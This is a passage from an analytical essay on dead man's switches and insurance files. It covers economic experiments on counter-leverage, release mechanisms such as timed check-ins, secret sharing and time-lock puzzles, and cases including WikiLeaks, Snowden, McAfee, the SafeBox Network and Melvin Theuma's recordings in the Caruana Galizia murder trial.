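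Reputation therefore supported a good deal of criminal cooperation without any exchange of evidence, but the people involved met repeatedly and could choose their partners. The driver has one boss, and the nearest thing he has to a public record is what he knows about what happened to earlier drivers.

### What the games leave out

All these games involve counter-leverage. They show that some people will pay to punish a partner who has cheated them, and that others change their behaviour because of this. But the player who could report was always able to do so at the end of the round. Nobody could have that player killed, or find and destroy the evidence. The computer also guaranteed that the Bologna labels were accurate, so players could not bluff. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a file protects its holder from murder.

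Even for counter-leverage, the small stakes limit what these experiments can show. The penalty in Bologna was 4 euros, and the lower fine in the cartel game was 1 euro. Players in the cartel game were less willing to report when it cost them more, so an accomplice who would go to prison alongside the boss may be even less willing. But a person facing ruin may also be angrier than a student who has lost a euro, and anger makes revenge more likely. Experiments with such small sums can't show which effect is stronger.

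The partners were also roughly equal in power, whereas a boss usually has more money and more ways to do harm than an accomplice. *Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation* (Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah, 2012) describes an experiment in which senior players could coerce junior ones. Seniors repeatedly tried to exploit juniors, but succeeded only when the juniors lacked full information about how their effort affected the seniors' earnings. The design could be a starting point for a study of bosses and accomplices, though it concerns effort at work rather than evidence of a crime.

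None of these experiments includes a dead man's switch, but it is fairly clear what an experiment with one would need. One player, the boss, would lose 10 euros if exposed. The other, the accomplice, could expose the boss at any time, perhaps for a reward. The boss could pay 1 euro to remove the accomplice, who would then lose all earnings and could take no further action. Before the boss decided, the accomplice could set up a file that the computer would release, with some known probability, if the boss removed the accomplice. The stakes have the same ratio as in the driver's example, so the same ten-point threshold applies.

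The experimenters could then compare bosses who face no file, a secret file, a declared file with proof, and a declared file that may be a bluff. If the model of the boss's choice is right, a secret file will protect the accomplice no better than having none, and even a proven file will protect him less when the reward for informing is larger. Asking bosses to estimate their chance of exposure, and paying them for accuracy, would show whether those who were wrong to remove the accomplice had misjudged that chance or reasoned badly.

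The design would also need a third player to keep the file, whom the boss could try to bribe, so that experimenters could compare a human keeper with automatic release. Some accomplices should miss a check-in by accident, to show how often each arrangement releases the file by mistake. The experiment could test how bosses reason about a file, but not how many would be prepared to kill, because pressing a button to remove a stranger from a game is much easier than ordering a killing.

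## Leakers' dead man's switches and what became of them

A short calculation can roughly estimate how often a switch would release its file by mistake, but it is harder to find out whether switches protect anyone. The best-known ones belonged to leakers, threatened journalists and a fugitive software millionaire, all of whom wanted the world to know about their files.

### Ways to arrange the release

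The simplest method, the driver's, is to give someone the file with instructions. Nick P, a commenter on Schneier's post, described a version that he said came from the KGB. The holder posts a coded message to a partner at regular intervals, and the partner opens the package if a message doesn't arrive. He thought this worked as long as opponents could not reach the partner, and that it worked better over a short period than a long one.

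A program can take the partner's place. Suppose the driver has to send it a message every week and has a 1 per cent chance of forgetting in any given week. If a single miss makes the program release the recordings, his chance of getting through a year without triggering it by mistake is 0.99 to the power of 52, or 59 per cent. That leaves a 41 per cent chance that the recordings come out while he is alive and well, which might get him killed. He can make the program wait for several misses in a row, but then it will also take longer to release the recordings after his death.

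| Misses in a row needed | Chance of a mistaken release within a year | Delay between death and release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | Up to 1 week |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 3 | 0.005% (about 1 in 20,000) | 2 to 3 weeks |

These figures assume that missing one week makes him no more likely to miss the next. But a driver in hospital would miss several check-ins for the same reason. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that illness or an accident stops him checking in for three weeks, the risk in the last row is about 2 per cent, or 400 times the figure shown.

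Deathswitch, the commercial service mentioned earlier, let users choose a check-in interval of one to 240 days, according to 40Tech (2010). If they did not reply, the service went into "Worry Mode", prompting them again, trying a second email address and contacting a friend they had named. These extra steps make a mistaken release less likely, but they also give an adversary more time. LastSignal, an open-source program that Hackaday (2026) describes, tries to contact its owner once a month by default and acts only after several missed check-ins. A boss who killed a LastSignal user could have months to look for the computer running the program.

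A switch also has to outlast its owner. The Dish's *Signed, Sealed, Delivered After Death* (2014) reports that in November 2014 Deathswitch had thousands of users, and that premium customers could schedule an anniversary email to a widow to be sent 30 years after their deaths. The service closed less than a year later. People can run LastSignal on their own machines instead of depending on a company, but someone then has to keep the machine running after the owner is dead or in jail, and police who search the house may take it.

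A leaker who fears that someone will destroy a file can encrypt it, let thousands of people download it, and hold back the key. The leaker can then release the file by publishing the key in one short message. The leaker has to trust whoever holds the key, and can never recall the file. If the key gets out by accident, even ten years later, everyone who kept a copy can read it.

**Splitting the key** among several keepers makes the leaker less dependent on any one of them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979, now known as Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the leaker wants any three of five keepers to be able to recover it. The leaker picks a curve that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as

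*y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*²,

and gives each keeper one point on it. The keepers' values, for *x* from 1 to 5, are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so three keepers can work back to the 7. Two keepers could draw such a curve through any starting value, so they cannot tell which is right. (Real systems use huge numbers and calculate with remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing at all.)

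If each of the five keepers is 90 per cent likely to cooperate, at least three will do so about 99 per cent of the time, which is enough to release the file. A single keeper would release it 90 per cent of the time. Splitting the file also protects against betrayal. If each keeper has a 10 per cent chance of selling out, an adversary can buy the three shares needed to open the file less than 1 per cent of the time. If two shares were enough, that would rise to 8 per cent.

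This arithmetic assumes that the keepers fail independently, which may not be true. People tend to choose friends or colleagues, who often know each other, live under the same police force and use the same software. The holder's murder could frighten all of them at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one event stops all five, release succeeds about 94 per cent of the time, and adding more keepers exposed to the same event cannot raise that above 95 per cent. A keeper in another country who has never met the others may add more protection than several more friends.

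**Time-lock encryption** doesn't require anyone to hold the key. Ronald Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner proposed a form of it in 1996. The key is the answer to a calculation that anyone can do, but only slowly. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*, and repeats the process with that remainder, perhaps trillions of times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The person who sets the puzzle knows the two prime numbers that multiply to make *n*, and can use them to calculate the answer quickly.

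The weakness of a time-lock puzzle is that its designer has to guess how fast computers will become. In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. In a newer approach, a group of servers publishes keys at set times. The timing is accurate, but users have to trust that the servers will still exist and that their operators will not conspire to open files early.

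A time lock opens whether or not anything has happened to the owner, so it is not strictly a dead man's switch. It might still protect the driver from murder, because his boss would gain little by killing him if the recordings were coming out anyway. But he could not use them as counter-leverage, since he could not stop the release. A commenter on Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target* argued that this was an advantage, because nobody would have a reason to torture the owner into calling it off.

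### WikiLeaks and the wrong file

WikiLeaks posted its first insurance file in the summer of 2010 and held back the key. That December its founder, Julian Assange, told readers of *The Guardian* that the key parts would come out automatically if something happened to the group. Days later British police arrested him on a Swedish warrant, and no key appeared. WikiLeaks posted more insurance files in 2013 and 2016, one of them larger than 300 gigabytes. It did not release a key when police took Assange from the Ecuadorian embassy in London in April 2019, or during the five years he then spent in a British prison.

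Because WikiLeaks never specified what counted as "something happening", outsiders cannot tell whether the switch failed, arrest was never the trigger, or the group changed its mind. A vague trigger lets the holder avoid releasing a file over a minor event, but it also lets a government jail the holder, see that nothing follows, and take the next warning less seriously.

A different encrypted file did become readable, by accident. In 2010 Assange gave David Leigh, a journalist at *The Guardian*, the password to a file of about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Leigh and his colleague Luke Harding printed the password in a book in February 2011. The newspaper later said they had understood it to be temporary. By then, WikiLeaks supporters had copied the encrypted file around the internet as part of a larger archive, and changing the password would not have affected those copies.

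That August, German newspapers reported that both the file and its password were in circulation. On 2 September WikiLeaks published all the cables without removing sources' names, and its newspaper partners condemned the decision. Argaw Ashine, an Ethiopian journalist named in one of the cables, fled his country after officials questioned him about it. People often confuse this file with the insurance file. A commenter on Schneier's post, for example, believed that the insurance key had leaked. The mistake is understandable, because both were encrypted files held by thousands of strangers, and the same kind of accident could have opened either.

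### What Snowden said he had arranged

In June 2013, Greenwald revealed that Snowden had handed out encrypted copies of his archive. The next month, Greenwald said the American government should be on its knees every day praying that nothing happened to Snowden (quoted in Truthdig's *Greenwald*). When critics called this blackmail, Greenwald replied in a Common Dreams column (2013) that the charge was absurd. He wrote that Snowden did not think the government was trying to kill him and had simply taken precautions against every eventuality.

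The arrangement may also have been meant to ensure that the stories came out. Common Dreams' *Is 'Doomsday Cache' Story Latest Effort to Smear Snowden?* (2013) describes this as the main aim, ahead of protecting Snowden from injury. Scattered copies are enough to ensure publication, even without a threat.

Later accounts of the arrangement conflicted. In October Snowden told Risen (2013), in *Snowden Says He Took No Secret Files to Russia*, that he had given all his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and kept no copies. The following month seven current and former American officials and other sources described a "doomsday" cache on a data cloud, according to Dawn's *Spies worry over 'doomsday' cache stashed by Edward Snowden* (2013). They said it included the names of intelligence personnel and needed several passwords to open. Snowden rejected the story in an interview with *Vanity Fair*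 and said he knew he had exactly zero documents, according to McCauley (2014), in *The Snowden Saga*.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because other people could have held encrypted copies while Snowden held none. If the officials sincerely believed the file existed, it could have deterred them even if, as Snowden said, there was no such file. They may also have exaggerated, since a cache of agents' names made Snowden look more dangerous than documents about surveillance did.

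Snowden also insisted, in a letter to the former senator Gordon Humphrey, that nobody could force the secrets out of him. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden says data can't leak if he doesn't want it to* pointed out that if his death would release the files, somebody else had to know how to open them, and that spy agencies are good at getting such knowledge by trickery, bribery or coercion.

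Snowden has lived in Russia ever since, and no release has followed. That is weak evidence that the switch protected him, because Russia gave him asylum and Greenwald already had thousands of documents, which would have been published even if Snowden had been killed. At most, the switch deterred the government from killing him to suppress documents the journalists did not have, so it would have had very little deterrent effect if they had everything.

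Documents given to a news organisation may not stay available. In 2014, First Look Media, the publisher of *The Intercept*, began housing Greenwald's part of the Snowden archive, which it kept offline and well secured. *First Look Media Shutting Down Access to Snowden NSA Archives*, by Schneier, reports that the company later shut down access. Schneier guessed that this meant access by outside journalists, and noted that the archive had produced fewer stories in recent years.

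### Who gains if the holder dies

Schneier objected that someone might kill Snowden to get the documents published, and his readers replied that the United States would now have to protect him. Both arguments depend on who wants the documents published and who wants them kept secret.

Other readers doubted that such killers would be easy to find. One noted that anyone who wanted the documents released would need to be sure that they contained nothing damaging to themselves. Another thought that a group capable of killing Snowden could probably make him release the files instead. Techdirt concluded that the danger came more from individuals who wanted to cause chaos than from rival states. It added that the public would blame the American government for his death whoever was responsible, which gave Washington a further reason to keep him safe.

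A government threatened by a leaker's dead man's switch has a reason to keep him alive, but it could do so by imprisoning him. *Thoughts on Snowden's Dead Man's Switch*, a post on the blog Discourse.net, quotes a commenter who thought the switch made it more urgent to capture Snowden before somebody else killed him.

The reply also assumes that the government's main concern is to keep the documents secret. One of Schneier's readers thought it was to punish leakers whatever the consequences, and predicted that the government would kill Snowden to show others that nothing could protect them. That prediction was wrong, but the simple model of deterrence does omit what a principal might gain from the holder's death besides silence, such as the obedience of everyone who hears about it. Any such gain must be subtracted from K, the cost of the killing. If the gain is larger than K, the file protects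 its holder only if killing him would make exposure more likely than leaving him alive.

For Snowden, the reply looks stronger than the objection, since few people both wanted everything published and could reach him in Moscow. The driver is in a worse position because his boss's rivals live in the same city. But unlike a leaker who warns a government through the press, he can reduce the danger by telling her privately.

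### What an adversary can check

On the cryptographers' mailing list, Jerry Leichter argued that StealthMonger had drawn a false dichotomy between a program that an adversary can inspect and private instructions to a lawyer, which an adversary cannot confirm. Both must exist somewhere to work, either on a particular machine or in a particular lawyer's office, and an adversary who finds the place can interfere. He thought a machine would be even easier to interfere with than a lawyer. In his view, publishing the code shows that working copies could be running in any number of unknown places, and finding one lawyer with such instructions likewise shows that other lawyers might have them.

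Leichter's point seems right. Reading the code shows that a switch of this design would work, but not that anyone has started one or that the secret inside is worth fearing. StealthMonger gave the example of a program that alone could grant permission to open a secret file, and called it cryptographically weak. Whoever controlled the computer could presumably open the file or turn the program off. To prove that a particular switch is running, the holder has to reveal something about where it is, which helps the adversary disable it.

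John McAfee, who founded the antivirus company that bears his name, offered no proof that he had the files he threatened to release. In June 2019, while avoiding the American tax authorities, he wrote on Twitter that he had collected files on government corruption and that more than 31 terabytes of incriminating data would go to the press if he was arrested or disappeared. Spanish police arrested him at Barcelona airport in October 2020. In June 2021 he died in a Spanish prison cell, hours after news that a court had approved his extradition to the United States. The autopsy found that he had killed himself, which his widow disputed. No data appeared after his arrest or his death.

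The most likely explanation is that John McAfee had no such files, but a faulty switch or a frightened keeper would also explain why nothing was released. The day after he died, a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, and some of his followers believed a rumour, based on a tweet he never wrote, that he had stored the files there. The threat did not stop the United States from seeking his extradition. Such a public bluff may give bosses more reason to doubt people who do have files.

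### Journalists who leave instructions

The SafeBox Network is a more careful attempt to make such a warning believable. Forbidden Stories, a Paris-based organisation that continues the work of journalists who have been killed or jailed, set it up in 2022. A threatened journalist sends the organisation drafts and evidence, an account of the threats, and instructions on how to continue the work. Forbidden Stories' *What is the SafeBox Network?* reports that 258 journalists and newsrooms in 36 countries have done so.

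When a journalist is murdered, abducted or imprisoned, Forbidden Stories does not automatically publish their documents. According to its *SafeBox Network FAQ*, staff first study the documents for leads to pursue, and bring in partner newsrooms only if an investigation looks feasible and relevant. This avoids the accidental releases that a timer can cause, and it means that nobody publishes an untested accusation just because its author is dead. However, an adversary can see that attacking a journalist may not lead to publication. Laurent Richard, who founded the organisation, appears to recognise this problem. In his foreword to Forbidden Stories' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), he sets the goal of publishing an investigation every time someone kills, jails or abducts a journalist, arguing that a more automatic response will be a stronger deterrent. The organisation published ten investigations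 in 2025, far fewer than that goal would require.

Members of the SafeBox Network decide whether to announce that they have joined. Forbidden Stories (2025) reports that about 85 per cent use the network as a public deterrent, and GIJN's *Using the SafeBox Network to Protect Stories* mentions that some even put bumper stickers on their cars. Tamia Villavicencio, an Ecuadorian journalist whose father, also a journalist, was killed, warned his killers in a widely shared video that silencing her would only spread news of their crimes around the world.

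Anyone who doubts such a claim can check the organisation's public directory of members who have announced that they belong. This partly solves the mailing list's problem. An adversary who could identify a lawyer could also interfere with that lawyer. Here everyone knows who keeps the files, but they are encrypted and stored offline in several places, and the network's local correspondents hold none of them. A Colombian gang would struggle to get at files held by a team in Paris. The organisation's reputation also depends on following through, which makes it the kind of agent Schelling recommended for carrying out a threat.

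It is still unknown whether this deters anyone. Forbidden Stories says deterrence is difficult to measure and relies on the word of several members who feel that public support has reduced the pressure on them. A comparison with other journalists would have to account for the unusual danger that members are already in when they join. Counting the threats each member received before and after announcing membership might be more informative.

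Deterrence failed in the case of Rafael Moreno, who reported on corruption in the Colombian province of Córdoba. In the summer of 2022 he found a bullet on his motorcycle, with a note saying that the rest of the magazine was ready for him. He held up the bullet in a live Facebook video and told whoever had sent it that they would not silence him. *Assassination of Rafael Moreno* (Dupont de Dinechin, 2023) recounts that he began sharing his latest investigation with the SafeBox team on 7 October. Nine days later a gunman shot him dead in the bar and grill he ran.

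Moreno was still joining the network, so his killers probably did not know about it. If so, his file was in effect secret, and his murder is not evidence against the deterrent value of a declared one. Thirty journalists took up his investigations, as he had instructed, and 32 news outlets published the results in April 2023. The outlets reported that two successive administrations in the town of Puerto Libertador had signed 99 contracts, worth a total of 3 million dollars, with 13 businesspeople close to a former mayor. According to Raw Story, this was the first time Forbidden Stories had followed instructions that a journalist left before being murdered.

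Much of the material came from outside the SafeBox. Four days after the murder, Moreno's widow returned with relatives and journalists to the apartment he had used as an office and found a pile of documents on the table. The team also searched thousands of his emails. Anyone who emptied the apartment during those four days could have destroyed part of the evidence, which is a reason for the driver to send recordings to the keeper as he makes them.

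Publication did not make everyone safe. OCCRP's *New Evidence Validates Findings of Murdered Colombian Journalist* reports that gunmen killed the 22-year-old son of Walter Álvarez, a journalist who had accompanied Moreno on reporting trips. A month later, Álvarez received a message saying he would soon be keeping Moreno company. Another colleague, Yamir Pico, also received death threats. Nobody has established who ordered Moreno's murder. The same kind of threat can stop keepers who seem independent of each other, and it might have stopped both Álvarez and Pico if they had been the only keepers of the file.

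### A state and a boss

Most leakers want their documents published, and use a dead man's switch to make sure they are. An accomplice like the driver would rather his recordings stayed private, partly because his own crimes are on them. His boss can therefore hope he will stay silent, whereas the American government had no such hope with Snowden.

A government can also arrest a leaker, hold a trial and imprison the leaker for decades without setting off a switch that responds only to death. If arrest is also a trigger, the government can weigh the damage and may accept it, since the officials who decide seldom go to prison over what comes out. The driver's boss has fewer ways to deal with him short of killing him, because she cannot lawfully lock him up, but she would go to prison herself if the file were released.

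A leaker's switch usually protects him less against a state as time passes. A reader of Schneier's post observed that the American government's chance of breaching Snowden's switch would grow while the value of his information shrank. An agency can replace a compromised system or move an exposed agent, but the boss cannot undo a crime she ordered, and a recording of her giving the order may still convict her long afterwards. However, if she has met most of the driver's friends, she can find the keeper without an intelligence service.

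Moreno's career falls between the two. He worked for Espedito Duque, the mayor of Puerto Libertador, until 2017, and then investigated him. In 2021 he filed a 21-page complaint accusing Duque of corruption and embezzlement, which received no reply. Duque called Moreno's reporting personal revenge. Moreno worked largely from public contracts, which other reporters could download after his death and check against the unfinished roads and buildings. An accomplice's evidence is usually not public. It may be an order given aloud with nobody else in the room, and if the only recording disappears with him, other people have far less to investigate.

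## The middleman's recordings in the Caruana Galizia murder case

Melvin Theuma, a taxi driver in Malta, was in much the same position as the driver in the invented case. He says he carried money and orders for a rich man, came to fear him and secretly recorded him. Theuma has admitted arranging the murder of the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, and he says the businessman Yorgen Fenech told him to do it. Fenech denied any involvement, and a jury acquitted him in September 2026. Fenech's alleged part in the murder, and any motive he might have had for silencing Theuma, are therefore only claims by Theuma and the prosecution.

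### The murder and the man in the middle

Caruana Galizia reported on corruption in Maltese politics and business. On 16 October 2017 a bomb in her car killed her near her home. That December police arrested Vince Muscat and the brothers Alfred and George Degiorgio, and all three later pleaded guilty. Two other men are serving life sentences for complicity, after prosecutors accused them of supplying the bomb, according to ABC News' *Jury in Malta acquits businessman in killing of investigative journalist* (2026).

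Theuma knew Fenech through horse racing and worked from a taxi stand at the Hilton hotel with Fenech's permission. In December 2019 he testified that Fenech had asked him in the spring of 2017 to contact the Degiorgios because he wanted Caruana Galizia killed, and later handed him an envelope with 150,000 euros. The Malta Independent, where Caruana Galizia had been a columnist, covered that hearing minute by minute in *Yorgen Fenech case* (2019).

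After the arrests, Theuma sent the prisoners money through a third Degiorgio brother. He said he had never told them Fenech's name, which left him in danger from both the prisoners and Fenech. The prisoners could identify him but nobody above him, and George Degiorgio sent word that he should fear them more than anyone outside. Theuma also believed that only he could connect Fenech to the killers. Fenech shook his head in the dock when Theuma told the court that if Fenech killed him, Fenech "would be relaxed".

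### Why he began to record

Theuma started recording in 2018, when he realised that Muscat was talking to the police. MaltaToday's *Melvin Theuma testifies in Daphne Caruana Galizia murder compilation* reports that he was afraid of taking the blame for the whole murder, since the killers knew of nobody above him. A recording could show that someone else had given the orders, which would help him even if nobody tried to kill him. The Malta Independent's *Theuma back on the witness stand as Fenech trial enters day 34* (2026) quotes him as saying of Fenech, "He's a lion and I'm a mosquito." He told jurors in August 2026 that he had feared betrayal and thought only the recordings could protect him.

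Theuma made the first recording with a phone hidden in his sock. He made another when he picked up Fenech and his children from the airport, using a phone in airplane mode in the car's console. The Shift News' *Case against mastermind in journalist death continues* (2020) reports that in this recording Fenech talks about a football match before Theuma brings up bail for the three prisoners.

By June 2018 the police, who had been listening to the Degiorgios' calls from prison, understood that Theuma was taping somebody. Keith Arnaud, who led the investigation, told the 2026 trial that they did not yet know whom, or whether the recordings would be useful as evidence. According to The Shift News' *The ice cream box that led the police to Keith Schembri* (2026), the police put off arresting Theuma because they might have had to release him after 48 hours, by which time he would have learned what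 they knew. They also wanted to make sure they got the recordings when they caught him.

### What was in the box

Theuma kept his evidence in an ice cream box. When police opened it in front of a magistrate in November 2019, they found three mobile phones, three USB sticks, a voice recorder, cables and sheets of paper. The box also held pictures of a phone screen showing messages from a "Yorgen", and a photograph of Theuma with Keith Schembri, then the prime minister's chief of staff. A court expert extracted 198 gigabytes of data from the devices.

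Accounts differ about the handwritten letter. Arnaud testified in 2019 that police had found it at Fenech's home, and that in it Theuma wrote that Fenech and Schembri were plotting to eliminate him. Theuma told the police that only one copy existed and that he had given it to Fenech, to show him that killing Theuma would not solve his problem because other evidence existed. But MaltaToday's *Caruana Galizia assassination* lists a letter among the contents of the box. *Hurry Up and Kill Her (Part 8)*, an instalment from a 2020 Italian book on the murder, does too, and describes the letter as addressed to whoever found it.

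There may have been two documents. *The Unswept Corners of Daphne's Murder* (Bouvart and Michel, 2020) quotes a note in capital letters in which Theuma says he was the middleman and offers proof of who hired him and paid for the bomb. That reads like a message to the police, whereas the letter Arnaud described was a warning to Fenech. Arnaud's sworn testimony is better evidence of where police found the warning than the other two accounts.

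It is also unclear who would have received the box if Theuma had died. Lovin Malta's *Hunt Is On For Fresh Recordings Where Melvin Theuma Shares Fears* states, without citing testimony, that he planned to send it to investigators and political figures if someone murdered him, but does not explain how. Press reports of what he and Arnaud said about the box do not mention anyone keeping it for him, a timer, or instructions to a friend or lawyer. The devices held several copies of the same recordings, which protected them if one phone broke. But Theuma was carrying all of those devices in one box when police arrested him, and a killer who took the box would have taken all of those copies.

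On this evidence, Theuma had an insurance file but probably no dead man's switch. Edwin Brincat, an old friend and mentor who knew about the recordings, was the closest thing to a keeper. Theuma confirmed in court that Brincat had asked him to hand them over, but Theuma still had the box containing them when the police came.

### How Fenech learned of the recordings

Theuma wanted to take the recordings to the police and ask for a pardon. Brincat told jurors that he advised against it because he thought the police might not believe Theuma, or might seize and destroy the tapes. He suggested telling Fenech instead, hoping Fenech would use his contacts to help. Theuma later told Brincat that he had taken the tapes to Portomaso, the complex where Fenech worked, according to The Shift News' *Melvin Theuma’s mentor testifies about disgraced commissioner’s botched intervention* (2026).

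Theuma dated Fenech's discovery to 15 October 2018, the day before the first anniversary of the murder. He said he handed Fenech the box that day and told him what was on the USB sticks. He had a box of evidence again a year later, so he must have taken this one back or put together another.

Fenech also heard about the recordings from Johann Cremona, a business associate and a friend of both men. Lovin Malta's *A Look At The Exact Moment Yorgen Fenech Found Out* gives part of the conversation that followed, which Theuma also recorded. Fenech said he was very disappointed, and told Theuma to switch off his phone and explain himself. Theuma replied that he had started recording only after a man from the prime minister's office approached him about bail for the prisoners. He said it had happened once and would not happen again.

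That man was Kenneth Camilleri, a former security guard to the prime minister. Theuma says Camilleri promised that the prisoners would get bail. Camilleri told police that Theuma had approached him, and that he had agreed to deal with the matter only to get rid of Theuma.

Theuma used the letter to try to convince Fenech that the evidence would survive Theuma's death. He also apologized, played down the recordings and promised to stop, to try to convince Fenech that he could still be trusted. Schelling's analysis implies that an accomplice in this position needs to do both, but the more Theuma played down the recordings, the less reason Fenech had to fear them.

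### What changed afterwards

The two men stayed in contact. The Malta Independent (2020) reported from the pre-trial hearings that when Theuma wrote that a public inquiry into the murder would put him in his grave, Fenech replied that no one would hurt him. Such promises did not entirely reassure Theuma. MaltaToday's *Caruana Galizia murder compilation* reports his testimony that, after the murder, he threw away food and wine from Fenech for fear of poison and cancelled a trip to France that Fenech had paid for.

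Theuma's recordings and testimony also suggest that he could expect money from Fenech. In one recording, Fenech offered to help him buy a property after he lost access to a bank loan, according to The Shift News. Cremona told Theuma that Fenech would pay any fines from an investigation into Theuma's illegal lottery. A boss might make such offers to keep an accomplice quiet, but a friend might make them too, and Theuma said he and Fenech had been close.

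The pressure on Theuma to get rid of the recordings grew as his arrest approached. Lovin Malta's *Melvin Theuma Pressured To Destroy Crucial Tapes Three Weeks Before Arrest* describes a conversation in which Cremona asked him where the recordings were and urged him to dispose of them. Theuma told the court he would never have done so, because they gave him a better chance of a pardon than Muscat had. The Shift News reports that Cremona later told the jury he had often bluffed or exaggerated in these conversations to keep Theuma calm.

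On 13 November 2019, Fenech messaged Theuma to tell him to be completely sure that everything was "clean". Theuma assured him that there was nothing left. Theuma had first used the file as a warning, but if Fenech believed it was gone, the recordings could no longer deter anyone. Refusing to destroy them, however, would have shown that Theuma was preparing to talk. The police found him with the box the next day.

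### The arrest and the pardon

The police had planned to raid Theuma over money laundering, partly to get the recordings. When they learned on 14 November that he knew about the raid, they arrested him at once. He was carrying the sealed box and told officers he wanted to open it in front of the police commissioner. He also wanted a lawyer from the Nationalist Party, which was then in opposition, because he did not trust people close to the government.

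Theuma's lawyers asked for a presidential pardon. By 19 November the prime minister, the attorney general and the police commissioner had signed an agreement promising him one if he disclosed everything he knew. The armed forces stopped Fenech's yacht on 20 November as he left Malta, and police arrested him. Theuma received his pardon on 25 November, after investigators had corroborated what he told them. The Malta Independent's *‘Even after she died, he still wanted to kill her’* (2026) reports that the pardon's terms also covered what he knew of other major crimes. A magistrate warned him that he could lose his immunity if he lied.

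Muscat had sought a pardon first. Arnaud said Muscat's account fitted the police evidence perfectly, but much of it was hearsay. The authorities initially refused him, and he was sentenced to 15 years in 2021. Theuma had dealt with both sides and could offer recordings as well as testimony, so his estimate of their relative chances of a pardon proved right.

Fenech also asked for a pardon and accused Schembri of being behind the murder. In the laboratory games, a threat to report someone was much less effective when that person could safely go to the authorities first. Fenech and Theuma both tried to reach an agreement with the authorities, but Theuma was arrested six days earlier and already had his evidence in a box.

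The prosecution now relied heavily on him. In July 2020, while under police protection, he attempted suicide the day before he was due in court. He survived and later resumed his testimony. Had he died, the prosecution could have lost much of its case, even though the police had the recordings.

### The trial

Fenech's trial began on 1 July 2026. More than ten hours of Theuma's recordings of him were central to the prosecution, according to *Ex-Chief of Staff for Malta’s Former Prime Minister Testifies Against Childhood Friend* (Bonnici, 2026). Theuma testified for about a week in August, explaining the recordings and then defending his account of the murder.

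The defence argued that Schembri had ordered the killing and that the state had covered it up. Schembri denied this over three days of testimony, and prosecutors have not charged him with the murder. He told the court that things Fenech once said over a drink made him think Fenech might have been responsible.

The Degiorgio brothers supported the defence's account. Bonnici (2026), in *Hitmen Name Former Minister and Chief of Staff*, reports that both named Schembri and a former minister, Chris Cardona, and that George claimed Theuma had said Schembri sent him. The prosecutor pointed out that George had given a statement and testified three times since 2024 without mentioning any of this, and George admitted he had held back the full story. Cardona had dismissed earlier claims about him as "nonsense", according to MaltaToday's *Melvin Theuma claims he feared Yorgen Fenech and Keith Schembri*.

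Under cross-examination, Theuma said he had visited the prime minister's office only once before the murder. The defence produced a visitor slip dated 2 March 2017 with his identity card number, recording a stay of more than two and a half hours. He called it false and asked for an expert to compare the signature with his own. The Malta Independent's *Yorgen Fenech trial* (2026) also describes a message from 28 February 2017 in which he told his partner's daughter that he had a government job. In 2019 he had testified that the call leading to this job came two days after Fenech first asked him to contact the killers, and that Fenech made this request in the weeks before the June election was announced. If the message and its date are genuine, he had the job well before then.

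The jury acquitted Fenech of complicity and conspiracy by eight votes to one on 2 September 2026, after a 55-day trial with more than 100 witnesses. Sadek (2026) reported that day in *Jury acquits Maltese business tycoon in the murder of Daphne Caruana Galizia* that the prosecution was expected to appeal.

### What may have weakened the recordings

The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody knows how much weight they gave the recordings. The Malta Independent's *How Yorgen Fenech’s acquittal could shape Malta in the months to come* (2026) attributes their doubt to the defence's claim that Schembri gave the order. This journalist's interpretation is plausible because the defence had given the jury another suspect and reasons to distrust the investigation. A scene-of-crime officer, for example, testified that those searching Schembri's home took only what he told them to take.

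Theuma's own file helped make this account plausible. It included the photograph of him with Schembri, and his letter accused both Schembri and Fenech of plotting against him. He later swore that Fenech was the mastermind, and said he had mentioned Schembri only because the two were friends and he feared they would have him locked up. Naming a powerful friend who would also be in trouble if the letter came out made sense as a way to frighten Fenech, but it also gave the defence another person to blame in court.

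Several recordings were so hard to follow that the judge let jurors listen to parts through headphones. The defence objected when prosecutors suggested what a speaker was saying, because there were no official transcripts. Fenech referred to people as "my friend" or "that guy", and Theuma told the jury whom he meant. In the first recording, the two discuss Muscat's attempt to get a pardon, and Fenech says, "If he leaks us, we'll expose him." The published extract doesn't make clear who "he" is.

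Theuma's recorded words were not always accurate. On the airport tape, he said Schembri had spoken to him about bail. When questioned in court in 2020, he said he had heard this from Camilleri and had assumed Schembri sent Camilleri. Some of the talk may also have been staged. Theuma testified that Fenech coached him on conversations meant to mislead investigators who might be listening, according to The Shift News. These problems are well documented, but the claim that they affected the verdict is an inference.

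**Theuma had chosen what to record and keep.** In his closing speech to the jury, defence lawyer Charles Mercieca said that Theuma had kept some recordings while others were missing, and raised doubts about both those he handed over and those he claimed to have destroyed. Mercieca also asked why Theuma needed such broad immunity if the police already had the recordings, as The Malta Independent's *Defence challenges Theuma’s credibility in Yorgen Fenech trial closing arguments* (2026) reports. One answer is that the police needed Theuma to explain them, but then the jury had to trust a man who had escaped prosecution by naming Fenech and had started recording to show that someone else was to blame.

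An accomplice who keeps a file as insurance has no reason to record everything, and may have good reason to delete whatever makes him look worse. A court can treat those gaps as a sign that he is hiding something.

Theuma made his recordings in 2018 and 2019, after the murder, so none of them captures the order to kill. Someone who had ordered a murder might talk about bail, payments to prisoners and police leaks, but so might someone who became involved in covering it up. Arnaud testified in 2019 that in one passage Fenech could be heard telling Theuma that he had given him the 150,000 euros up front. That would be strong evidence if the jury heard it the same way, but the defence complained at the time that the court was getting an inspector's interpretation instead of the recording. Whatever Fenech said after he knew about the recordings is also harder to interpret, because he may have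 chosen his words for a hidden phone, although Theuma maintained that Fenech had believed his promise to stop. It is again an inference that the timing mattered to the jury.

### Whether the file did what Theuma wanted

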